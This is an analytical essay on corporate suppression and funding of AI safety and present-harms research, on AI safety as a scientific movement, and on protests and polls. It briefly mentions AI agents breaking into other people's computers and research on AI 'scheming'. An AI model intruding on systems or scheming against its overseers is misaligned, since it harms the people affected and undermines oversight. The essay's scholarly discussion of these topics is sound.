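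Researchers who study present harms have made more specific complaints. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, was known for a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini. It found that facial-analysis systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from their data. This time the subject was a technology that Google was developing and already used in its search engine.

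Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying, and Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI*, a WIRED opinion piece by friends of hers, gives her side and cites a Reuters report that Google had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" on sensitive topics. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said that the paper had reached the company's reviewers one day before its deadline instead of two weeks before, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased.

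Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

OpenAI gave a similar reason when it parted ways with three safety researchers in 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company found that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it, and early coverage included no statement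 from the researchers.

If the information concerned a danger that OpenAI was keeping quiet, the dismissals would look like suppression. If it was an ordinary trade secret, most employers would have done the same. The public can't tell which it was, because the rules that protect a company's commercial secrets also cover evidence about its safety. In a 2024 letter covered by The Hill, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

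### Meta's research on children

In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that two current and two former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children who used the company's virtual-reality headsets. The employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed this research. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, said his boss had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in virtual reality. Meta replied that the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said its headset division had approval for nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022.

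This is only a parallel to present-harms research, since headsets aren't AI systems. It is useful because Meta's figure is compatible with the allegation. A company could approve 180 studies and still stop the few whose results would help somebody sue it.

The disputes at Google and Meta involve specific pieces of research, a paper and a recording, whereas disputes over AI safety have mostly involved computing power and the pace of launches. The public record therefore provides stronger evidence that companies suppress particular findings when the findings are about products people already use. Legal liability might explain the difference. A parent can sue over an injured child, but a company takes little legal risk by publishing a paper on how to align a superintelligence that doesn't exist. That explanation will weaken if AI agents keep breaking into other people's computers. The public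 record is also a poor sample because it includes only the disputes that somebody was willing to reveal.

### What the companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* used the companies' publications up to the end of 2025 to gauge their priorities. A language model classified each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The sample consisted of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Safety's share fell markedly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for caution, but rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

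These trends are based on few titles. OpenAI averages about six posts a year, so in a typical year one more or one fewer about safety would move its share by about 17 percentage points. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company said more about products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, while doing as much safety research as before. The percentages also can't be used to rank the three companies, because their publishing habits differ and a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to a paper in an index.

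Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, which is too vague to check. Bloomberg's headcount of 3.4% across four companies is more precise, but it leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. Neither measure covers research that a company finished but didn't publish. The blogger who counted the titles had heard from safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. That is second-hand evidence from a few acquaintances, but it is relevant because papers that never get permission can't appear in any count.

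### Studies a company would rather not have

A company can prevent research without forbidding it. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research*, argues that companies use salaries, career advancement and prestige to steer researchers towards profitable questions. This is plausible but hard to test, since almost any pattern of research would fit it. A better test is to first name studies that a company would rather not have, and then check whether its staff publish them.

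An AI company has little reason to publish an estimate of how many people its chatbot has harmed if a court could use the number. It would hesitate to report that its safety tests miss dangerous behaviour in a model already on sale, or that a rival's model is safer. It would probably also avoid evidence that it should slow down. Research on getting models to follow instructions is far more welcome, since customers want that too.

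But AI companies have lately been calling for a slowdown. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down. After Amodei's essay in September, Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). An employee who produced evidence for slowing down would have been supporting the chief executive's position.

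The companies, however, have endorsed slowing down together. The July statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Its text, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" on every company and country. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work without loss of their commercial advantage. The unwelcome finding would be that a company should slow down even if its rivals carry on.

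Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it. The leader does have less to lose if everyone slows down. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a New York politician says tech companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. These are good reasons to check what the companies do, but they don't show that Amodei is insincere. He also committed, regardless of what rivals do, to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Altman said he would commit to similar oversight.

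Amodei argues that he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak for alignment researchers to have learned much from the extra time, whereas today's models give them plenty to study. If he is right, some alignment research was missing because nobody had suitable models to experiment on. The argument is convenient for a company that builds such models, but it could still be true. It applies less to agent foundations, where much of the research is mathematical and doesn't need a powerful model.

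The July statement also raises the question of whether insiders can be challengers. Hess includes engineers among his mobilised publics, so a thousand employees who organise across rival companies could plausibly count as challengers. Amodei is harder to count as one because he sets Anthropic's priorities, even if he feels that competitors compel his decisions.

### Topics and conclusions

Google employed people to study the ethics of AI, and Meta approved studies of young people's safety. The disputes at those companies were about what particular research had found. Judging by topic misses the researchers' complaints, because neither subject would count as undone there.

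Using a study's conclusions to decide whether the science is still undone would be worse. Someone certain that AI development must stop could call the science undone until a study agreed, and dismiss any that didn't. Research can be complete and still disappoint the people who asked for it, as the residents who sampled their own air found.

A better test is whether a competent employee can study a question at the company, get an answer the company dislikes and publish it. The superalignment team's experiment passes easily, because a disappointing result would have done little harm to OpenAI's sales. Gebru's paper failed this test at Google, but it appeared in March 2021 anyway, partly because it had co-authors at the University of Washington, whom Google couldn't instruct to withdraw it.

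This test also shows a difference between undone research and hidden research. If Sattizahn's account is correct, somebody interviewed the German teenager, but the public learned nothing from the interview until Sattizahn spoke out. Frickel and colleagues' definition doesn't obviously include a finished study that a company has hidden. The remedies also differ, since a grant can pay for a study nobody has done but a hidden one has to be disclosed.

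Medicine partly addresses the problem of hidden results by having researchers register clinical trials before starting them, so that others can notice when the results never appear. AI companies could register their safety studies the same way, with exceptions for work that would help somebody build a weapon. A register wouldn't reveal studies that employees never dared to propose, but evaluators embedded in a company might, if they could choose their own questions and publish the answers without its permission.

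## AI safety as a movement led by high-status scientists

Rich donors and company insiders fit awkwardly into the usual picture of undone science, but another sociological theory expects a new field to have people like them behind it. Scott Frickel, the lead author of the 2010 paper on undone science, had developed this theory five years earlier with Neil Gross. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, asked why some researchers manage to change what their colleagues study while others fail. They defined a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". They proposed four tendencies:

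1. A movement is more likely to arise when high-status people object to the main trends in their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed if it can get resources such as money, jobs and prestige.
3. It does better with more places where members can meet possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments.
4. Its success depends on describing its ideas in terms that appeal to people already working in the field.

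Status matters because dissent is risky, and a famous professor can survive its failure more easily than a junior one. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, highlights a contrast with ordinary social movements, whose leaders have rarely come from the social elite. Under this theory, it is normal for a field to have Geoffrey Hinton among its leaders, though it looks odd compared with the residents of Norco.

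*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on the blog Understanding Society, objects to Frickel and Gross calling their account a "general theory". It argues that they list conditions that help a movement but say little about how particular institutions and networks bring about change. This is a weakness because nearly every successful field eventually acquires money and students, so finding both in AI safety proves little unless they arrived early enough to explain its success.

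### Status came late

The people who started AI safety had no standing in the field they wanted to change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to Transformer, many of today's leading researchers say his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction helped draw them in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, had a good academic position, but not in computer science.

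Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had far more scientific prestige and raised the subject decades earlier. Wang cites a 1960 essay in which Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. No field of AI safety followed. Frickel and Gross claim only that high-status complaints make a movement more likely, so these cases don't refute them. But Wiener's case suggests that status achieves little without research money, people to recruit and suitable machines to experiment on.

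Eminent computer scientists joined later. Many AI researchers signed an open letter from a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and the next year Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. In 2023 Hinton left Google, at 75, to speak freely about the risks. According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross expected older scholars to lead movements with ties to wider social movements, because the risk to their careers would matter less to them. Hinton fits that description well, although he was objecting to a trend he had helped to start.

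AI safety's early advocates also took an interest in the theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for MIRI's website, Muehlhauser (2014) quoted the four propositions to Frickel and asked who might use such research. Frickel thought the obvious audience was academics who want to change the direction of their field. He compared the theory to "a recipe for building and sustaining expert collective action", though one still under development. He also thought that ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances, and that it is largely a mistake to believe the best new ideas drive science. The interview shows that MIRI knew about the theory, but not that anyone applied it.

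### Money, recruits and a cleaning robot

AI safety fits the theory's other conditions better, although it met many of them outside universities. *R5* names money and chances to publish as the two fundamental resources. Donors supplied the money, and the movement created its own places to publish. Many researchers post on LessWrong, a public forum, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where new members must first earn existing members' trust.

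The theory also expects members of a successful movement to take secure university posts. Many safety researchers have instead taken jobs at companies and nonprofits. Universities struggle to compete, since the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Frickel and Gross had academic disciplines in mind, and may have underestimated how far a field can develop without many professors.

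AI safety attracts many would-be researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that admission is nearly as competitive as at Harvard.

The movement also found a better way to describe its ideas. Bostrom's best-known example was a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips, which uses up everything on Earth, including people, to make more. In 2016 Dario Amodei and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot instead. They asked, for example, how to keep the robot from knocking over a vase in order to clean faster. A machine-learning researcher could work on this problem without an opinion about human extinction.

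Governments have been less attached to the word "safety". In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its equivalent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A description that persuades researchers may therefore not keep appealing to ministers.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues examined AI safety's rise more critically in their 2024 study. Her collaborators were Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, according to the Princeton CITP page for a talk on the research. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that the work began in 2022. The group started looking for AI safety researchers through the Future Fund, the grant-maker linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November.

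They then analysed four "sites" where the field builds its membership and ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that the people involved form an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and that its community-building and research sustain each other.

They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows debates about AI and the future on online forums. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety research on the same forums. The process plausibly continues as forecasts make the problem seem urgent, prizes draw attention to particular questions, and the next campus group reads the resulting papers.

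Frickel and Gross would expect something similar in any growing field. Physics students also join societies, read a common set of books and get jobs from people who read the same books earlier. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth, so their study can't show that the process is stronger in AI safety than in AI ethics. They started from a donor's grants, which probably led them to the people with the closest ties to donors. Such ties had become much less typical of safety papers at the main conferences by 2026.

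Ahmed's more worrying claim, made on the podcast, is that people post research that hasn't been peer-reviewed and others quickly build on it because the subject feels so urgent. A mistake could then spread through the forums, forecasts and career advice before anyone outside the community noticed it.

*Whose Safety?* uses the study to support a harsher verdict. It calls the field insular and repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects the field's intellectual roots to eugenics. Such a connection would be a good reason to examine the field's values, but we can't use it to judge whether a particular experiment on a language model is sound.

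### Is the field too closed?

Many insiders share the worry about insularity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, which included a question about the community's mistakes. The experts complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect something had gone wrong.

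Transformer's earlier article on insularity describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, friends and homes. (Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.) The article gives examples of how this might distort research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (trying to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Another group compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems to research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it.

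Some of Transformer's readers defended the field. One thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, because training organisations now look for people outside the old circles, for instance by advertising on LinkedIn. Another, who wanted a more balanced article, said that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that the British institute received so many good proposals for a £15 million grant programme that it could fund only half of those it wanted to. But a reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed that the field spends too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions.

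Others in the field doubt that journals would help. In *Publish or Perish*, a discussion on LessWrong, someone from neuroscience called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

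The growing number of conference papers supports the defenders, since conferences have reviewers, but reviewers seldom repeat an experiment. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. The test is also severe, because nobody has had time to replicate a new result when the paper announcing it comes out. Still, Navaie has a good reason to ask more of this field than of the rest of AI research. A safety researcher has to show that something terrible won't happen, and a system that behaves well 99.9% of the time may not be good enough.

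Some alignment researchers are trying to build ties with academia. In early 2026, the announcement *An Alignment Journal* introduced a peer-reviewed journal with Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel as managing editors. They planned to pay reviewers and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. One reader pointed out that the announcement seemed to address LessWrong more than general academics. The organisers replied that this was mostly just how they talked, and promised to work on it. By September, *The Alignment Journal* had named its boards and begun inviting papers.

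Insularity also affects what counts as undone science. A small circle that trains its own members and reads mostly its own work can list many gaps in research and still miss one obvious to a nurse or a labour lawyer. It may also list questions that another discipline has already answered.

### The field in 2010 and in 2026

The same research can fit both Frickel and Gross's theory, which explains how a field rises, and undone science, which explains why the knowledge was absent before. Concept Cartography's *scientific/intellectual movement (sim)* notes that the philosophers Inkeri Koskinen and Kristina Rolin applied Frickel and Gross's term to the movements that became gender studies, disability studies and indigenous studies. Those fields took up the concerns of people with little power in universities, so they are good candidates for undone science too. AI safety's success as a movement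 therefore doesn't rule it out as undone science.

In 2010 AI safety had a small nonprofit, a few philosophers at Oxford and a forum that was about a year old. It had very little money and hardly any champions among computer scientists. Frickel and Gross's theory predicts that such a movement will stay marginal, and AI safety did stay marginal for several years.

Undone science fits that period less well. The research was missing and a civil society group of sorts was asking for it, which roughly satisfies the loose definition. But it is hard to say which powerful people benefited from the gap. DeepMind began only that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist, so no AI company had much to fear from alignment research. The most plausible inequality was within science, where a self-taught writer struggled to get a hearing. But Wiener had no such trouble, so the lack of powerful AI systems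 to study probably mattered too.

By 2026 the situation had almost reversed. Companies now have both the motive and the means to keep some research from being done, but much of it is getting done anyway, and some of the most eminent scientists in AI are asking for more. The strict definition of undone science now fits particular questions that companies control better than it fits the whole field.

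The theory also implies that a movement ends when its members' colleagues stop resisting it and its programme becomes ordinary science. Parts of AI safety have probably reached that point. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and is now a routine step in making a chatbot.

The two theories differ on whose resistance matters. Frickel and Gross were interested in resistance from other scientists, which has faded as students and conferences have taken up AI safety. Undone science is mainly about resistance from governments and industries, which can continue long after a subject becomes respectable among academics.

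### Protesters and polls

AI safety would look more like the standard cases of undone science if it had a popular following as well as famous scientists, and it has at least begun to acquire one. In March 2026, a rally called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer described them as mostly men and nearly all white. Another rally followed in September outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in the same city (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

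That month, Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) still raised the question of why so few people in Germany protested over their worries about AI. The activist it profiled, Benjamin Schmidt, had given up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. The crowds then grew slightly. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports around 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds at a London march on 5 December.

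The range of groups involved has changed more than the size of the crowds. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call for an American walkout on 20 October, lists 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. The list doesn't show how many people walked out, but these organisations have their own members and did not grow out of LessWrong. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a similar mix of scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren.

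In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on a conservative American blog, Eastman (2026) dismissed the September protests as manufactured. Every movement needs some money and planning, so T-shirts and organisers don't make a protest fake. The accusation would matter for undone science if the groups had donors but no real members, but a nurses' union has members.

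Opinion surveys show widespread unease about AI, but less about the dangers that AI safety researchers emphasise. In an NBC News poll that Transformer reported in spring 2026, voters' net opinion of AI was more negative than their net opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. A 2025 poll by Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety, especially in technical jobs. In the same poll, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Both polls predate the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, so the ranking of concerns may have changed.

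Advocates disagree about whether to seek a mass following. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that arguments about safety will never outweigh the industry's money unless large groups of voters support them. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would drop extinction risk in favour of causes such as blocking data centres, and would squander the field's reputation for expertise. Advocates may also be able to win political support without one. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that the campaign group ControlAI used cold emails to reach politicians and briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 backed its campaign on extinction risk and superintelligence.

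The protesters' demands matter more to the question of undone science. PauseAI wants a moratorium on advanced AI, the walkout's organisers want a freeze, and the London marchers wanted regulation and an end to the expansion of data centres. These are mainly demands for action, like Brian Butler's call for California's regulators to cut pollution instead of studying residents. But a pause that lasts until somebody can show how to build AI safely depends on safety research, so PauseAI's supporters could reasonably want more of it. Someone marching against a data centre has less reason to want more funding for alignment research. If a nurses' union asked for a study, it would more likely be about the AI systems already in its members' hospitals than about superintelligence.

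## The claim that research on present harms is the truly undone science

A nurses' union that asked for such a study would fit the usual picture of undone science much better than Geoffrey Hinton does. Nurses have little say over the software their hospitals buy, and the company selling it has little reason to go looking for its mistakes. Several critics of AI safety think that most research on AI's present harms is in a similar position. Put together, their arguments amount to this:

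1. AI's present harms fall mostly on people with little power.
2. Knowing more about these harms would help those people confront companies and governments.
3. Funders starve the research that would produce this knowledge, and companies block it.
4. AI safety draws attention away from present harms, or serves the companies.
5. So research on present harms is undone science, and AI safety research is not.

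Nobody seems to have made the whole argument in this form, and most of the critics hold only part of it.

### Who believes what

Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, this drive produces systems that "harm marginalized groups and centralize power", while the people behind it talk about safety to avoid accountability. But Gebru and Torres object to building AGI, which some AI safety researchers also want to stop. They want researchers to stick to defined tasks "for which we can develop safety protocols", so they don't oppose safety research as such.

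Baker and Hanna, two researchers from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google, make the complaint about money more clearly. In *AI Ethics Are in Danger. Funding Independent Research Could Help*, they call for research organisations that are free of corporate profit motives and that compensate the communities they work with. Someone could agree with all of this and also want more alignment research.

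AlgorithmWatch makes the fullest case that AI safety diverts resources. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. A longtermist can multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by the vast number of people who might otherwise live, and the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. Loi and colleagues add that this suits AI companies, because if AI stays under control, warnings about superintelligence do the companies no harm, and if it doesn't, everyone will have worse problems than lost profits.

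Both points are weaker than they look. Someone who expects a catastrophe within their own lifetime can justify trying to prevent it without counting future generations. And safety concerns can cost companies money, for example by delaying a launch, long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Loi and colleagues also say that they take long-term risks seriously, and that research on the two kinds of harm could in theory inform each other. They don't conclude that AI safety research isn't worth doing.

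*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in Nature that made the charge of distraction more bluntly, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The claims about who suffers and how knowledge would help them are easier to accept. Discrimination and surveillance do fall mainly on people with little power, although AI can also harm well-paid professionals, such as a lawyer embarrassed by an invented court citation. Good evidence may matter even more for AI than it did for cigarettes. Abdalla and Abdalla observe in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) that it is much easier to point to a death than to show that a recommendation algorithm is hurting a democracy. Some people, like Brian Butler in California, already know enough and want action, but many others would have to prove their case to a court or a regulator.

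### Four papers in a hundred

The best evidence that companies neglect present harms comes from Strauss and colleagues. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce things like text and images) published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. This research made up a slightly larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). But company researchers concentrated on work done before a system is released, and left ethics and bias to the universities.

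Strauss and colleagues separately searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They divided the credit for joint papers between institutions. By this count, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) and 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%) dealt with such topics.

These percentages are shares of everything the institutions published on generative AI, including work on making models more capable, so they don't mean that only 4% of safety research deals with present harms. The search also had no keywords for bias or discrimination.

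The universities' figure is the more surprising of the two. A professor at Berkeley loses no sales by showing that a chatbot misleads patients, yet the universities did only a little better than the companies. The individual topics give a clearer sign of commercial influence:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
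| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy, which every customer wants, at twice the universities' rate, but about misinformation at only about a third of the universities' rate. Hardly anyone wrote about persuasion and flattery, though with so few papers a single research group could change the result.

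The keywords make all these counts rough. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would catch a paper about building a diagnostic tool and miss one about patients that used none of those words. Only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety or reliability research. And because the collection covers only generative AI, it leaves out much of what ethics researchers study, such as facial recognition and credit scoring. Conferences publish hundreds of papers a year on fairness and bias, so present-harms research as a whole isn't scarce. Strauss and colleagues have found a shortage in one part of it, research on what happens once people are using the products.

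They blame this shortage partly on commercial incentives and partly on what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with existential risk that spread from the companies to the universities. Their counts can't separate the two causes. They list Stanford HAI among the university centres through which the ideology spread, but its annual index tracks papers on fairness and privacy, so at least that example is doubtful.

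### Private conversations

A simpler explanation for the universities' low figure is that they don't have the data. Strauss and colleagues list what the companies don't share, including logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. Outsiders rely on incidents reported in the press and a few old or limited collections of chats.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, compare this to a world in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had legal reasons to keep it private. Their evidence comes mainly from social media. Most platforms gave researchers extensive data in the mid-2010s, then cut back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. X, formerly Twitter, told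 some researchers to delete everything they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

Even when a company shares data, outside researchers can end up like the residents of Norco, with plenty of data but not the part they most need. Meta is working with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, to give four research teams data about teenagers on its platform, but the teams are not allowed to ask which content the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

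Chatbots are harder to study than social media because people mostly use them in private. A researcher who loses official access to a social network can still collect public posts, at some legal risk, but there is no public record of what a chatbot told a lonely teenager. Companies have a legitimate reason to guard these conversations, which contain people's secrets, and sharing data with researchers has led to misuse before: Cambridge Analytica got its data through an academic. But secrecy also lets a company withhold evidence that could make it lose a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers limited samples with privacy protections, and accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements.

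This is the strongest part of the critics' argument. The research is missing because the people its findings could embarrass control the evidence, which is close to what Hess meant by a structured absence. It isn't undoable in Howard's sense, because a company with the logs could start now.

### Governments step back

Public money could make researchers less dependent on the companies. In 2019 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued in Nature that companies must not keep the power to frame research on how their own systems affect society. He wanted governments to fund independent research and insist that industry share enough data to be held accountable, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019).

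The American government has since moved the other way. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American computer science, began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, and within a few months it had cancelled more than 1,000. Many concerned diversity in science education and had nothing to do with AI, and a federal judge later ordered the NSF to restore some of the grants at the University of California. But the NSF also said it would not support research on combating misinformation if it could be used to restrict protected speech, which gave researchers planning to study AI-generated falsehoods good reason to choose another subject.

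When the British and American AI safety institutes were renamed, their agendas narrowed. Britain's government said its AI Security Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. WIRED reported that new instructions to the American institute's outside partners had dropped the terms "AI fairness" and "responsible AI", but also "AI safety".

These decisions support the claim that powerful institutions are blocking research on present harms. They give much weaker support to the claim that AI safety is to blame, since the American officials who disliked research on fairness also disliked the word "safety". Safety research lost less, though. Both institutes kept working on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are central to research on catastrophic misuse and, unlike bias, are connected to national security.

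### Foundations on the other side

Present-harms research has also had rich donors for years. In 2017, donors including the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman put about $27 million into a fund for the ethics and governance of AI. The donors recalled that AI ethics was just emerging as a field at the time, according to an evaluation published by the Knight Foundation (2022), which also gave to the fund.

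The sums have grown since then. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Two years later, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* introduced a coalition of ten foundations that plans to spend the $500 million over five years. The coalition's interests include democracy, education, work, culture and security.

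That is an average of $100 million a year, against the roughly $1.8 billion that AI safety's donors expected to give in 2026. Much of the coalition's money also won't pay for research. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, its first shared grants included $500,000 each for DAIR, the AI Now Institute and eight other organisations, among them a journalism centre and a group that uses art to explore memory. Another $3 million went to a project that will bring people together in libraries to discuss AI. The Humanity AI (2026) call for proposals offers $10 million more for community-led projects, which may well involve something other than research.

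Coefficient's grant to the alignment organisation Resolution was 320 times as large as Humanity AI's grant to DAIR. DAIR has other funders, and research on discrimination usually needs less computing power than research on alignment. Even so, research on present harms is short of money compared with AI safety, though foundations do not ignore it.

Strauss and colleagues received money from three foundations, one of which, the Omidyar Network, also belongs to Humanity AI. This doesn't make their findings wrong. But if critics dismiss AI safety merely because billionaires fund it, to be consistent they would also have to dismiss the best study on their own side.

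Companies have paid for work on present harms too. Amazon and the NSF jointly sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits to explore how AI might help in areas such as social services and local news. The nonprofits can spend the money as they like, but the foundation didn't set up the fund to study the harm AI has done to people.

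### When companies pay for ethics

Critics can reply that company money makes the problem worse. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics since 2015 and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a big technology company. When they added past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, the share rose to 97%.

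Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of academic research with that of the American tobacco industry, which set up a council in the 1950s to pay for supposedly independent research on smoking. The industry's lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous, and steered money towards research on other causes of lung cancer, including keeping birds as pets. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies have the same intentions. They argue that the money influences research even if nobody means it to, because professors adapt their proposals to what a funder is likely to approve.

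In the same study, 48 of the 83 AI professors with traceable funding had received company money directly, which is also 58%. Companies were apparently funding AI professors in general, and ethics researchers were about as likely as the rest to receive the money. The funding could still distort their work, but the 58% isn't evidence of a special effort to capture ethics research.

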